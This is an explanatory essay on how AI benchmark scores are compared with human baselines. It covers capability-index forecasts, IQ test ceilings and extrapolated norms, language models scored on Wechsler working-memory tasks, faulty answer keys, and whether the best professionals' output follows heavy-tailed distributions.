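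The top tier has the weakest evidence, with only two scores, both 90%. One belongs to a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the other to the top player on GeoBench, an image-based test. The lab's definition of a top performer mentions Fields Medal winners, but the list contains no score from one. The definition also includes anyone in the top 5% of test-takers.

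### The forecast for October 2027

The lab drew a straight line through the capabilities of the leading AI systems. The line passes the average human in December 2022, the skilled generalist in February 2024 and the domain expert in May 2025. It reaches the top performer in October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028. The lab states that this interval excludes uncertainty about the top performer's position.

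That uncertainty could easily be as large as the published interval, which is ten months wide. On a benchmark where α is 1, a person who scores 85% is 1.7 units above the benchmark's difficulty, a person who scores 90% is 2.2 units above it, and a person who scores 95% is 2.9 units above it. The lab's dates imply that AI gains about 0.8 units a year. If one such test set the threshold, a change in one person's score from 90% to 85% would move the crossing by about seven months, and a change from 90% to 95% would move it by about eleven.

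The rest of the forecast can be checked against newer models. Epoch AI publishes its scale in different units, with GPT-5 at 150 and Claude 3 Opus at 126.5. The lab places Claude 3 Opus just above the skilled generalist, so one of the lab's units equals about 19 of Epoch AI's points, and the top-performer threshold is about 182. By this rough conversion, Gemini 3 Pro reached the level of the expert committee, about 153, in November 2025. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has the highest score in Epoch AI's data up to August. Its score of 162.5 is about two fifths of the way from GPT-5 to the top performer.

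Since September 2024, the leading systems have gained about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's scale. At that rate they would reach 182 in about November 2027, so AI has kept to the pace the lab assumed. This is good evidence about how fast AI is improving, but not about whether the best people would score 182.

The gap between AI and people can look much larger on an individual benchmark than on the overall scale. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, compared with the expert committee's 35%, probably on an earlier version. On the overall scale, the model is only about half a unit above the committee.

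### When average people outrank experts

A scale with one number for each test-taker assumes that people and AI systems find the same things difficult. Ho and colleagues write that a single number cannot cleanly capture an AI's capabilities, and that they chose it for simplicity. It works fairly well among AI systems, accounting for about 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. However, Claude models score higher than it predicts on a programming test and lower on GeoBench, while Google's Gemini models score higher than it predicts on GeoBench.

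A shared scale works much less well once it includes people. When the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab put back the eight benchmarks it had removed, the average human ranked above both the skilled generalist and the domain expert.

This is partly because different groups of people had taken different tests. Several average-human scores come from tasks that were easy for people and hard for AI, such as VPCT, a visual test on which three volunteers scored 100%. The formula's difficulty estimates depend mostly on AI systems' scores, so VPCT counted as a hard test and the volunteers got a lot of credit for their scores. Many of these tasks had no recorded scores from experts, and skilled generalists had mostly taken hard scientific tests such as GPQA Diamond.

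The lab tried filling the gaps by assuming that skilled generalists and experts would score 100% wherever average people had scored above 90%. Most expert groups then ranked above the average human again, but the average human still ranked higher than the lab thought reasonable. The lab suspects that missing data explains this too, since nobody had tested average people on the hardest benchmarks.

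Complete data would not entirely solve the problem. Suppose that a typical adult beats an AI on visual puzzles and loses to it on graduate-level science. Under the formula, the one with the higher capability number gets the higher score on every benchmark. The adult's number would therefore have to be higher than the AI's to fit the puzzle results and lower to fit the science results. No pair of numbers can fit both, however many people take the tests.

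Removing the benchmarks on which people did best compared with AI avoids this contradiction but narrows the claim. The lab says its main results apply only to technical and scientific benchmarks. A reader who took the tiers as a ranking of general ability would therefore underestimate people.

### Four scales instead of one

The lab's next version, *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), estimates four abilities for each test-taker and how much each benchmark draws on each ability. It predicts scores left out of the calculation much better than a single scale does, which is strong evidence that one number is not enough. The lab named the four axes after the benchmarks that best define them: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI-2), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long practical tasks) and legacy question answering (older tests, most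 of them nearly solved).

By late August 2026, according to this analysis, AI had probably passed every human tier in scientific knowledge and reasoning. It was about level with the skilled generalist on long practical tasks. In fluid intelligence, it had probably passed the average human but not the experts, and the trend would reach the top performer's level in mid-2028. These separate estimates replaced the single forecast of October 2027.

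The lab doubts that the science result means AI surpasses the best scientists at research. Every AI system since 2023 scores above the human tiers on the science axis, including systems that nobody would have hired as scientists. The lab thinks the benchmarks mainly reward broad recall.

The four-axis model also needs strong assumptions, because only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score. One assumption is that a domain expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist at every skill. This is reasonable in most cases, but it means the sensible order of these tiers is assumed, not found. The list of human scores includes no domain experts or top performers on ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 or VPCT, the three benchmarks that best define fluid intelligence. Their lead over AI on that axis therefore depends largely on the assumed order. In four of the ten runs, the calculation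 settled on different positions for the human tiers, and AI was still below even the average human in fluid intelligence.

The top performer again has only two scores, one from GeoBench and the other the best human result on a reasoning collection called BIG-Bench Hard. The Olympiad medallist's 90% on MATH Level 5 was one of the two top-performer scores in March, but by August the same result counted as a domain-expert score. A shared scale was meant to end arguments about who belongs in which comparison group, but the positions of the human marks on this scale still depend on how those arguments are settled.

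Some researchers would not try to put AI and people on a shared scale. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) calls for tests designed for AI systems from the start. A question that requires reasoning from a person may require only memory from a language model that has seen thousands like it, so the same score can reflect different abilities. Romero and colleagues reply that people and AI systems tend to fail on the same questions when difficulty is measured well, citing tests on addition and anagrams. This agreement supports a shared scale for some kinds of task, though the reversed rankings suggest that it does not extend to all of them.

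### Measuring people and AI together

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, object that all of these approaches have people and AI work separately. Researchers usually consider a problem solved when an AI working alone beats a person working alone. Kulveit and colleagues would rather know how much more a person can achieve with an AI than without one. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, had already proposed "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks jointly.

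Part of the argument is that developers improve what benchmarks reward, so benchmarks that reward beating people encourage systems that replace workers. Tests of people and AI working together would instead encourage systems that make workers more productive. This is plausible, but Kulveit and colleagues offer no direct measurement of how strongly benchmarks influence what companies build.

A second argument is that solo tests don't measure abilities that matter in real work, such as asking a useful question, admitting uncertainty or helping a colleague learn. Kulveit and colleagues cite research by Bansal and others in which making an AI as accurate as possible on its own could make the human-AI team less effective, because people found the more complex system harder to predict. An AI with a higher solo score can therefore be the worse choice for a hospital whose doctors will check its answers.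 Solo tests could also greatly underestimate the danger of an AI helping someone make a biological weapon, because that danger depends partly on the person's own knowledge and persistence.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest basing a first benchmark on real faults and requests from open-source software projects. Participants would work without AI, with an AI throughout the task, or by passing work back and forth with one, and an AI would also work alone. Evaluators would measure the quality and speed of the work, whether people were right to accept or reject the AI's suggestions, and how well they could program without it afterwards. Because such studies are slow and expensive, Kulveit and colleagues would reserve them for systems close to release. They would keep solo tests, which they say answer a different question, for quick screening.

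For someone deciding how to use an AI at work, the result of people and AI working together is often more useful. The AppSci-Bench comparison came close to providing it, because the human participants could use the same AI model they were competing against. But such a result can't show whether the AI alone is better than the best people, and researchers still have to choose whom to test. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people differ in how well they work with AI. They also describe a study by Chen and Chan in which non-experts came closer to experts' quality when an AI gave them feedback on their own drafts, while experts did worse when the AI wrote the first version. A test of ordinary programmers working with AI could find a large benefit without showing whether the best programmers would gain anything.

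## Can tests tell apart the people at the top?

Psychologists' tests of mental ability work well for most people but badly for the few best. The usual cause is the ceiling effect, in which able test-takers all score at or near the maximum, so the test can't reliably tell them apart.

A ceiling can come from the questions or from the table that turns points into scores. The Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children (WISC), a widely used IQ test, has both kinds. Each part of the test has a scaled score with an average of 10 and a maximum of 19. According to *Extended Norms* (Raiford, Courville and colleagues, 2019), a child who has just turned six reaches 19 on the fifth edition's vocabulary part with 31 points out of 54. A child of the same age with all 54 points also gets 19, so the table discards a 23-point difference that the questions detected. An eleven-year-old needs 45 points for a 19.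 Even a better table would have only nine more points to separate the best eleven-year-olds, because the test has too few hard words.

### Two kinds of IQ

The first IQ scores, called ratio IQs, were a child's mental age divided by actual age, times 100. Mental age is the age at which a typical child does equally well, so a five-year-old who performs like a typical eight-year-old has a ratio IQ of 160. Ruf (2003), in *Use of the SB5 in the Assessment of High Abilities*, notes that children's minds develop in spurts and plateaus, so the same ratio can be rarer at one age than at another. Ratios also make little sense for adults, because nobody expects a typical 64-year-old to outscore a typical 40-year-old.

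Modern tests use standard-score IQs, which are based on rank. The test maker first gives the test to a group called the norming sample. It then ranks each later test-taker against people of the same age in that sample and converts the rank to a position on a normal curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Someone who does better than 84% of the age group gets 115, and someone who does better than 97.7% gets 130.

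A standard-score IQ therefore measures how rare a performance is, not how much better it is than other people's. If the best child in a country doubled her knowledge overnight, she would still rank first, and her ideal standard score would stay the same. These scores also can't show whether ability is heavy-tailed, because the conversion fits them to a normal curve whatever the true distribution of ability.

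### How many people stand behind a score of 160?

Pearson's page for the *Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children, Fourth Edition* gives a norming sample of 2,200 children, and the fifth edition's sample was the same size. The table shows how many children in a sample of that size would score above various levels if scores followed a normal curve.

| IQ | Standard deviations above the mean | Share of people above it | Expected number among 2,200 |
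|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 | 50 |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 740 | 3 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 0.07 |
| 180 | 5.3 | 1 in 20 million | 0.0001 |
| 210 | 7.3 | 1 in 9 trillion | practically none |

Fifty children above 130 are enough to place that score fairly well, but three above 145 are very few, and the sample probably contains nobody above 160. To find even three children above 160, a test maker would have to test about 95,000. Test makers therefore extrapolate scores that high, continuing the pattern of lower scores into a range where they have nobody to check it against.

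The problem is worse in practice, because the test compares children with others of their own age. If the 2,200 children were spread evenly over the ages from 6 to 16, each age group would have 200, and the chance that a given group included nobody above 145 would be 76%.

Raiford and colleagues report that 16 children in the fifth edition's sample scored 150 or higher on at least one composite, a score that combines several parts of the test. A normal curve predicts about one such child per composite, and they list 14 composites, so 16 is roughly the expected number. The match is weak evidence that ability follows the curve, because the scores had already been fitted to it.

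### Where the Stanford-Binet stops

The Stanford-Binet, the other leading IQ test, has handled its upper end in three ways. Form L-M, published in 1960 and given new norms in 1972, kept a modified ratio score. Psychologists could use a formula to calculate scores beyond its printed tables, and they found far more very high scores than a normal curve would predict. Ruf argues that higher scores on Form L-M did indicate higher ability, but couldn't be used to work out how many people were that able.

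The fourth edition, from 1986, switched to standard scores. Its three authors planned to stop at 148, three standard deviations (of 16 points each) above the mean. In *The Measurement of Giftedness*, Linda Silverman, a psychologist who directs the Gifted Development Center, recounts telephoning all three to ask why. Each explained that the norming sample had too few highly gifted children to go further. Robert Thorndike then agreed to extrapolate to 164. Elizabeth Hagen said in an interview that she had tried some questions that only children in gifted classes could solve, but left them out because they were useful for too few people. Leaving them out was sensible for a test that has to be quick and serve everybody, but it guaranteed a low ceiling.

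The fifth edition, from 2003, has a normal range up to 160 and an extended score that can in theory reach 225 by counting points beyond those needed for the top mark on each part. But the highest score among the 4,800 people in the norming sample was 148, although a normal curve would put about three of them above that. A score of 225 would be 8.3 standard deviations above the mean, or about one person in 25 quadrillion, so it can't be an observed rank, though it may be a useful label for a child who answered many hard questions.

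The same children can get very different scores from the two kinds of test. Silverman's centre gave 20 children both Form L-M and the third edition of the WISC. They averaged 173 on the first and 134 on the second, and individual gaps ranged from 14 to 60 points. If the two tests correlated at 0.8, luck in the first result and other differences between the tests would lower the average only to about 155. The different scoring and the WISC's lower ceiling probably explain the rest of the drop.

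### Why did Denver have so many exceptional children?

In 1989, Silverman reported in *Lost* that her centre had found over 115 children with IQs above 168 in ten years, including 23 above 180 on Form L-M. On a normal curve, one child in 100,000 would score above 168, so Colorado's 575,000 schoolchildren should have included fewer than six. Silverman concluded that highly gifted children are much more common than the curve predicts.

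She had support from two prominent psychologists. Lewis Terman, who created the Stanford-Binet, wrote in 1925 that he had found several times as many children at IQ 170 as theory predicted. Arthur Jensen thought in 1980 that IQs above 150 really were more common than a normal curve predicts, perhaps partly because very intelligent people tend to marry each other. He added that the excess is usually undetectable in samples of fewer than two or three thousand people.

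Surveys of the general population give this idea little support. In *Are There More Gifted People Than Would Be Expected*, Warne, Godwin and Smith (2013) examined ten large representative datasets, and most had about as many gifted people as a normal curve predicts, or fewer. This is good evidence against a general surplus of gifted people, but weaker evidence about scores above 168, because we would expect only one such person in a representative sample of 100,000.

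Referral may also explain why high-scoring children made up a large share of the centre's visitors, but not why there were so many of them. Parents take a child to a centre for the gifted because they have noticed something unusual, so it is unsurprising that a third of the first 40 children there scored above 150. But one office saw 115 children when the whole state was expected to have six. New children entered Colorado's schools over the ten years, which raises the expected number to about ten, and some families may have come from other states, but neither seems enough to explain the gap.

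The scoring probably explains most of it. Small errors in a scale's mean and spread can greatly change how many people score far out in the tail. Average test performance was rising by about 0.3 points a year, so by the mid-1980s the typical child would have scored about 104 on the 1972 norms. If the true standard deviation of these ratio-based scores was also 18 instead of 16, a normal curve, which has no fat tail, would put about 108 of 575,000 children above 168. Nobody measured these values in Colorado, but Ruf reports that the spread of the original ratio scores varied a lot with age before the test's developers smoothed it.

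Silverman objects that newer tests no longer identify exceptional children. A five-year-old with a mental age of eight would have scored 165 on the 1960 norms, 153 on the 1972 norms and less than 140 on the 1986 edition, while the average child's score would have fallen by only about eight points over the same period. She is right that the newer scores hide real differences between very able children. But the older, higher scores don't show how many such children there are. There could be modestly more of them than a normal distribution predicts, since no representative sample is large enough to rule that out.

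### Extending the Wechsler scales

Pearson eventually raised the ceiling of the WISC too, after requests from specialists in gifted education. In 2008 it published extended norms for the fourth edition, with top scores between 180 and 210 for children under ten, depending on age and composite. The norming sample was still the same 2,200 children, so the new scores were extrapolations, as the arithmetic above implies.

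The extended norms for the fifth edition followed in 2019 and raised the maximum score on each part from 19 to 28. In the vocabulary example, the six-year-old with 31 points still gets 19, but the one with 54 now gets 28. An eleven-year-old with a perfect vocabulary score gets only 23, because the new norms don't add harder questions.

Raiford, Silverman and colleagues tried the new scores on 108 highly gifted children. About 43% got a higher overall IQ, but the average rose only from 134.9 to 136.3 and the highest from 156 to 162. The highest score on any composite was 180, for verbal comprehension, which is well below the table's maximum of 210 even though the children were chosen for exceptional ability.

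This is good evidence that the extended norms can sort children who used to be tied at the top. It doesn't confirm that a child who scores 180 is one in 20 million. Checking that directly would require a sample of tens of millions of children of the same age.

### Giving 12-year-olds a college entrance test

Harder questions separate the best test-takers better than new tables do. Children can already get such questions through above-level testing, in which they take a test written for older people. American talent searches invite 12- and 13-year-olds who scored in about the top 5% on their school tests to take the SAT, a college entrance test for 17- and 18-year-olds. According to Silverman, children who scored at the 97th percentile on a school mathematics test can score anywhere from 200 to 800, the lowest and highest possible marks, on the SAT's mathematics section. *Above-Level Testing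 in K-12 Schools* (2025) describes how schools use the results to decide what work a child is ready for.

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), which Julian Stanley started at Johns Hopkins University in 1971, has followed such children into adult life to find out whether these differences matter later. Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001) describe five groups totaling over 6,000 participants. They followed up the most able group, 320 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 before age 13.

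*When lightning strikes twice* (Makel et al., 2016) repeated the exercise with 259 equally able children, identified by a single test at age 12 in a Duke University talent search. By age 40, 37% had doctorates, compared with roughly 2% of the general population, and 9% held patents.

That comparison doesn't show whether the top 1 in 10,000 do better than the rest of the top 1%, as SMPY's researchers believe they do. *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females*, by Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, covers two of SMPY's broader groups, drawn from the top 1% in mathematical reasoning and followed for forty years. In those groups, 4.1% of people had tenure at a major research university, compared with 4.3%, or about 11 people, in the Duke group.

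This comparison is too rough to show whether being 100 times rarer affects the chance of a top academic career, and tenure is only one kind of success. The two groups had similar rates, but the Duke participants were 40, while the others were in their early fifties and had had another decade to get tenure. Chance could also hide a difference, since 11 people out of 259 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 7%.

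A common criticism of these studies is that a high score can cause later success as well as predict it. Talent searches are meant to steer able children into advanced courses, and a 12-year-old who hears that she is one in 10,000 may get encouragement and opportunities that an equally able child who never took the test does not. Silverman also says the SAT measures achievement as much as intelligence, so children with good teaching have an advantage. The results are good evidence that above-level scores are informative, but much weaker evidence about how much of the later success came from ability.

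The method also requires an older group with a harder test. A 12-year-old can take a test for 17-year-olds, but there is no more advanced age group whose exam could separate the best adult mathematicians or lawyers.

### Language models on an adult intelligence test

These limits matter for AI because researchers have scored language models against IQ norms. In *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024) gave ten models parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale and compared their scores with the norms for people aged 25 to 29. Nine of the ten, including the already outdated GPT-3.5 Turbo, scored at or above the 99.5th percentile on working memory, the ability to hold and rearrange information in mind.

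The memory tasks have very low ceilings. The table shows the longest sequence in each, and how many people and models reached it.

| Task | Longest sequence | People aged 25–29 who reached it | Models that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat digits | 9 | 17.5% | 10 of 10 |
| Repeat digits backwards | 8 | 7% | 8 of 10 |
| Sort digits into order | 9 | 2.5% | 10 of 10 |
| Sort letters and numbers | 8 | 6% | 9 of 10 |

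On the first task, every model tied with more than one in six young adults. The overall percentile is higher because few people reach or approach the maximum on all the tasks, and because the score also includes mental arithmetic. But four of the models reached 150, the highest working-memory score on the scale, so their scores can't show whether they were slightly or vastly better than the best people.

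The percentile is based on few people. Most of the published percentages for this age group are multiples of half a percent, as they would be in a group of 200. If the group was that size, about one person would be above the 99.5th percentile, so a model at that mark has in effect been compared with a single very able young adult.

The test conditions also favoured the models. A person hears the digits once and has to remember them, while a language model has the whole sequence available as text when it answers. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues acknowledge this advantage. A fairer comparison might be with a person who has the digits written on a card, and almost anyone could read out nine digits that way.

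A percentile is also a weaker guide to a model's other abilities than to a person's. Abilities tend to go together in people, so when a person scores at the 99.5th percentile on one part of a test, a psychologist can reasonably expect good results on the others. That inference failed for two models. Gemini Nano, a small Google model, repeated nine digits forwards but only three backwards, a gap that about 1% of people show. GPT-4 Turbo scored 150 on working memory and 50 on perceptual reasoning, which uses pictures and patterns. Only about one person in a thousand has a gap that large.

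So "99.5th percentile" can mean that only about one young adult in 200 scores higher than the model's answers would. It can't mean that the model has a better memory than 99.5% of people, is generally more intelligent than they are, or would beat the best of them.

### A test that goes beyond human limits

A follow-up paper, *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026), introduced nine new tests, with sequences of up to 1,600 items instead of eight or nine. The model picks the correct sequence from four options. Gemini 1.5 Flash had scored 139 for working memory on the adult intelligence test, only 11 points below the maximum, so the human scale had almost no room to show progress by later models. On the four longer memory tests, Gemini 1.5 Flash got between 39% and 67% right, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much newer model,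 got 100% on all four.

The earlier weakness with pictures has also shrunk on the new tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 80% accurate at completing visual patterns, up from 29% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, and 97% accurate on algebra problems shown as pictures of scales, up from 31%.

But the new tests have no human norms. They compare models with an earlier model, so they can measure progress but not how people would perform. Gemini 3.1 Pro already scores 97% or higher on seven of the nine tests, and Galatzer-Levy and colleagues expect the set to be too easy to detect improvement in future models.

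Making a test harder for people doesn't necessarily make it harder for AI. The new vocabulary test used increasingly rare English words, but the models did about equally well on rare and common ones. Even the weakest model got 96% right. Test makers may therefore need one set of hard questions to tell the best people apart and another for the best AI systems.

### When the answer key is the ceiling

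Wrong answer keys create a ceiling that no amount of ability can raise. If 5% of a benchmark's keys are wrong, someone who answers every question correctly scores 95%. More generally, suppose that each question has four options, that a share e of the keys are wrong, and that a test-taker truly knows a share a of the answers and picks at random among the wrong options otherwise. The expected score is

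a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e/3.

The second term is the credit for mistakes that match a wrong key. If e is 5%, someone who is right 98% of the time scores about 93.1%, less than two points below a perfect test-taker. On a 200-question test, that is a difference of about four questions, which chance could easily mask.

A score above the ceiling is a warning sign. On this benchmark, an AI that scores 97% must have matched the key's wrong answers on at least 2% of the questions. It may have seen the key in training, or it may share a common misconception with the people who wrote the key. Either way, it would rank above a specialist who made no mistakes. Faulty keys also lowered SuperGLUE's ceiling. About a third of FrontierMath's problems had fatal errors, and if a correct solver lost credit on all of them, the ceiling was about 67%.

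Makers of ordinary exams can catch many errors in the answer key by looking for questions that strong candidates miss more often than weak ones. This check needs many strong candidates, but a benchmark at the limit of human ability may have only two or three. An evaluator could instead ask specialists to recheck every question where the best people or AI systems agree on an answer that differs from the key.

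## How far do the best performers stand above other professionals?

An IQ score can't show how far the best people are ahead of everyone else, because test makers fit the scores to a normal curve. Counts of what people produce, such as a salesperson's revenue or a scientist's number of articles, have no fixed maximum, and nobody adjusts them to fit a curve. Some psychologists have used such counts to argue that the best people are much further ahead than a normal curve allows. Others reply that the counts are misleading.

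The gap between the best professionals and ordinary ones affects what we can conclude from comparing an AI with ordinary ones. An AI that has overtaken typical lawyers is already close to the best if the best are only slightly better than typical, but it may still be far behind if they are ten times better.

### Counting articles, awards and goals

O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, collected counts for 633,263 people in 198 samples. For each sample, they calculated whether a normal curve or a power law (a Pareto distribution) came closer to the data. Under a power law with exponent a and minimum m, the share of people whose output exceeds x is

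(m/x)^a.

If a is 2, each doubling of output leaves a quarter as many people, a much slower decline than under a normal curve.

| Group | People | What counted as output | Samples closer to a power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 490,185 | Articles in the top five journals of their field, 2000 to mid-2009 | 54 of 54 |
| Entertainers | 17,750 | Mostly award nominations | 42 of 42 |
| Politicians | 42,745 | Elections won or time in office | 31 of 42 |
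| Athletes (successes) | about 25,000 | Goals, wins, medals and similar | 42 of 43 |
| Athletes (failures) | 57,300 | Errors, penalties and similar | 17 of 17 |

The 25,006 researchers in agriculture averaged 1.9 articles, with a standard deviation of 2.5. A normal curve with those values predicts that about 35 would have ten or more articles, but 460 did. Of 3,313 Grammy nominees, 64 had more than ten nominations, compared with the five that a normal curve predicts.

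But the normal curve was easy to beat. With that mean and standard deviation, it would give 23% of the agricultural researchers a negative number of articles. O'Boyle and Aguinis measured how poorly each curve fit with the chi-square statistic, which averaged about 44 trillion for the normal curve across the research fields and 23,888 for the power law. The power law also fit poorly, since a curve that matched the data would typically score no more than a few dozen. The results are good evidence that output is strongly skewed, but much weaker evidence that it follows a power law.

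### Is output the same as ability?

Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, argue that much of the skew comes from the measures. They list seven conditions that a measure must meet before anyone can infer the distribution of job performance from it. The examples in the table illustrate how a measure can fail.

| Condition | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| It reflects behaviour | An award also depends on publicity and on who else is competing |
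| It combines several behaviours | Most players are never sent off, so a count of that one event bunches at zero |
| It includes the full range of performers | A list of nominees omits everyone who was never nominated |
| It includes the full range of performance | A politician who wins by 1% gets the same credit as one who wins by 25% |
| It covers a fixed period | A career total mixes skill with the length of the career |
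| It compares similar jobs | A professor with a heavy teaching load has less time to write articles |
| Motivation does not distort it | A salesperson who has met a quota may stop trying |

In Olympic swimming, a small difference in ability can become a large difference in medal count. In 2008 Michael Phelps won one of his eight gold medals by a hundredth of a second, in a race that lasted about 50 seconds. Finishing fourth adds nothing to a swimmer's medal count. O'Boyle and Aguinis counted Olympic medals, and their swimming samples included only people who had won at least one.

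Marritt, in *The performance distribution in your organisation is not the one you think*, considers such selection the key point of the reply by Beck and colleagues. If the ability of a million people follows a normal curve, about 22,750 of them are more than two standard deviations above the mean. Of these, about 16,500 are within half a standard deviation of the cut-off, 4,900 are in the next half, 1,100 are in the half after that, and 230 are higher still. A researcher who studied only this group would find a distribution with a long right-hand tail, although the population's is symmetrical.

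The research samples had a similar problem because they included only people with at least one article in a leading journal. But selection from a normal curve can't produce a true power law. In the example, the numbers fall faster with each step, while under a power law they would fall more and more slowly.

O'Boyle and Aguinis partly anticipated the objection about career length. They also examined athletes' successes within one team in one season, and the power law still fit better in 84 of 94 samples. But these samples had only 9 to 30 athletes each, and regular players get many more chances to score than reserves.

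Beck and colleagues tested their argument with data from workplaces, laboratories, sport and computer simulations. A highly skewed distribution fitted better when a measure failed one or more of the conditions, while a normal curve fitted better when the measure came closer to meeting them. They concluded that many large departures from normality are artefacts of measurement.

A measure can also make performance look closer to a normal distribution than it is. O'Boyle and Aguinis left out supervisors' ratings because companies often tell managers to spread their ratings along a bell curve. Chambers (2016), in *Evaluating Indicators of Job Performance*, found that managers' ratings fitted a normal curve best, while objective measures fitted an exponential one. A manager who gives a good employee a 5 on a five-point scale can't give a higher mark to someone ten times as productive. Such ratings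 have a ceiling, as IQ tests do, so they can't settle the question either.

### How a small lead grows

Aguinis, O'Boyle and colleagues (2016), in *Cumulative Advantage*, responded by writing about "productivity" instead of "performance". They also quoted Beck and colleagues' statement that the original counts were far from normally distributed. The two sides therefore agree about much of the data, but Beck and colleagues are interested in how well people work, while Aguinis and colleagues are interested in how much they produce.

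Small differences in how well people work can become large differences in what they produce. Aguinis and colleagues emphasise cumulative advantage, in which early success brings more opportunities to succeed. In American football, the quarterback throws more often to the team's best receiver, who then scores more touchdowns without becoming faster or better at catching. A scientist with a few good articles attracts productive co-authors. Advantages at different stages of a project can also multiply. If a project has six stages and someone is 30% better than a colleague at each, the combined advantage is 1.3^6, or nearly fivefold.

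For the 2016 study, Aguinis and colleagues added bank tellers, typists, grocery checkers and other ordinary workers, bringing the total to 229 samples. Jobs with a low ceiling on output fitted a power law worst, which makes sense because assembly-line workers can't work faster than the line moves. But a job's complexity had almost no relation to how heavy its tail was (a correlation of −0.07 with the exponent). This is a reason to be cautious about assuming that the best people must be furthest ahead in the most demanding professions.

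*Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, by Joo, Aguinis and Bradley, was a later and more demanding test that compared seven possible distribution shapes on the 229 samples. Two of the three had also worked on the earlier research.

| Best description of the data | Number of samples |
|---|---|
| Power law with an exponential cutoff | 113 |
| Exponential | 58 |
| Lognormal | 13 |
| Normal | 11 |
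| Weibull | 8 |
| Pure power law | 5 |
| Undetermined | 21 |

In an exponential distribution, the number of people falls by the same factor with each fixed increase in output, such as ten more articles. A power law with an exponential cutoff starts like a power law and then falls faster, as an exponential does. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of output follows a normal curve, which happens when many separate advantages multiply. Its tail is heavier than an exponential's but lighter than a power law's.

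Only five samples fitted a pure power law best, and only 11 fitted a normal curve best. The strongest reading of the 2012 result was therefore wrong, but output is much more likely to follow a skewed distribution than a symmetrical one, at least for the kinds of work that researchers have counted.

The choice among the skewed shapes is less certain than the table suggests. In 41 of the 54 research fields, the statistical comparison did not identify a single best-fitting shape, so Joo and colleagues used tie-breaking rules that favour simpler shapes and put the lognormal at a disadvantage. The lognormal fit best in nine of the 13 fields where the comparison alone was decisive, so it is probably more common than the table shows.

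### From the best of a thousand to the best of a million

Estimates of how good the best living people are depend heavily on the exact shape of the distribution. Suppose an evaluator has tested 1,000 professionals and wants to know how much better the best of a million would be. Under a normal curve, the best result rises by about 1.6 standard deviations. Under a power law, it grows in proportion to n^(1/a), where n is the number of people and a is the tail exponent. If a is 2, the best output is multiplied by √1,000, or about 32.

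The next table gives the median best output as a multiple of the average. The assumed standard deviation is 20% of the average for the normal curve and 1 in the natural logarithm of output for the lognormal.

| Shape | Best of 1,000 | Best of 1,000,000 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.2 times |
| Exponential | 7.3 | 14 | 1.9 times |
| Lognormal | 15 | 76 | 5 times |
| Power law with exponent 2 | 19 | 600 | 32 times |

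At 1,000 people, the lognormal and the power law give similar estimates, and luck in who was tested could easily hide the difference. At a million, they differ by a factor of eight. Almost all human baselines include far fewer than 1,000 professionals, so an evaluator can't work out how good the best people are by testing ordinary professionals and extending the curve.

The exponent of 2 is a reasonable but slightly extreme example. Aguinis and colleagues found an average exponent of 3.35 across their samples, using a version of the formula whose exponent is one higher than ours. That corresponds to 2.35 here, which gives an increase of about 19 times. Even a 19-fold increase is probably too high for most jobs, because most of the tails that Joo and colleagues examined eventually became exponential.

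A percentile can hide these differences. Under the normal curve in the table, the best of a million people produces about a third more than someone at the 99th percentile, while under the power law the best person produces about 120 times as much. An AI at the 99th percentile of a profession could therefore be close to the best person or far below them, depending on how output is distributed.

Past output also overstates how far ahead the best people will be next time. Someone with 60 articles may be extremely able, but may also have had a well-funded laboratory, generous co-authors and good luck. *How much does performance differ between people?* therefore considers the performance one could expect in advance ("ex-ante" performance). The reviewers' best guess is that moderately to extremely heavy tails are widespread for complex tasks on which output can vary enormously. But they call this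 conclusion "debatable", and they finished the investigation a little less confident than before that highly heavy-tailed distributions are common.

AI developers need to distinguish between matching what the best people achieved over their careers and matching how well those people would do a new task under equal conditions. The counts support a large gap between the best and other professionals in career achievement. They are much weaker evidence of a gap on a new task, because reputation and co-authors can raise career counts but wouldn't give the person an advantage if they and an AI started the same task under equal conditions.

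### Is Einstein close to everyone else?

The size of the human range also affects how much warning people would get before AI overtakes the best of them. Suppose an AI's output on some task starts at the human average and doubles every year. By the figures in the table, it would match the best of a million people after one year under the normal curve, about four years under the exponential and more than nine under the power law.

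In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued that the human range of intelligence is narrow. He thought the "village idiot" and Einstein, whom people tend to picture at opposite ends of the scale, would be almost at the same point on a scale that also included mice and chimpanzees. If so, an AI could spend a long time below human level and then pass very quickly from the least able adult to beyond Einstein.

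The biological argument is that a complex organ such as the brain depends on many genes working together. Children get a mixture of both parents' genes, so the organ works reliably only if nearly everyone has the same essential parts. People can differ in the details, but Einstein can't have had a piece of mental machinery that everyone else lacked.

Even when a few people produce far more than everyone else, the range of human ability could still be narrow, because a small difference in ability can produce a large difference in results. But we can't conclude from a shared brain design that the range is narrow on any particular task. Nearly everyone has the brain structures needed to play chess, yet a beginner has practically no chance against a world champion. Training and small inherited differences can add up to a large gap in skill.

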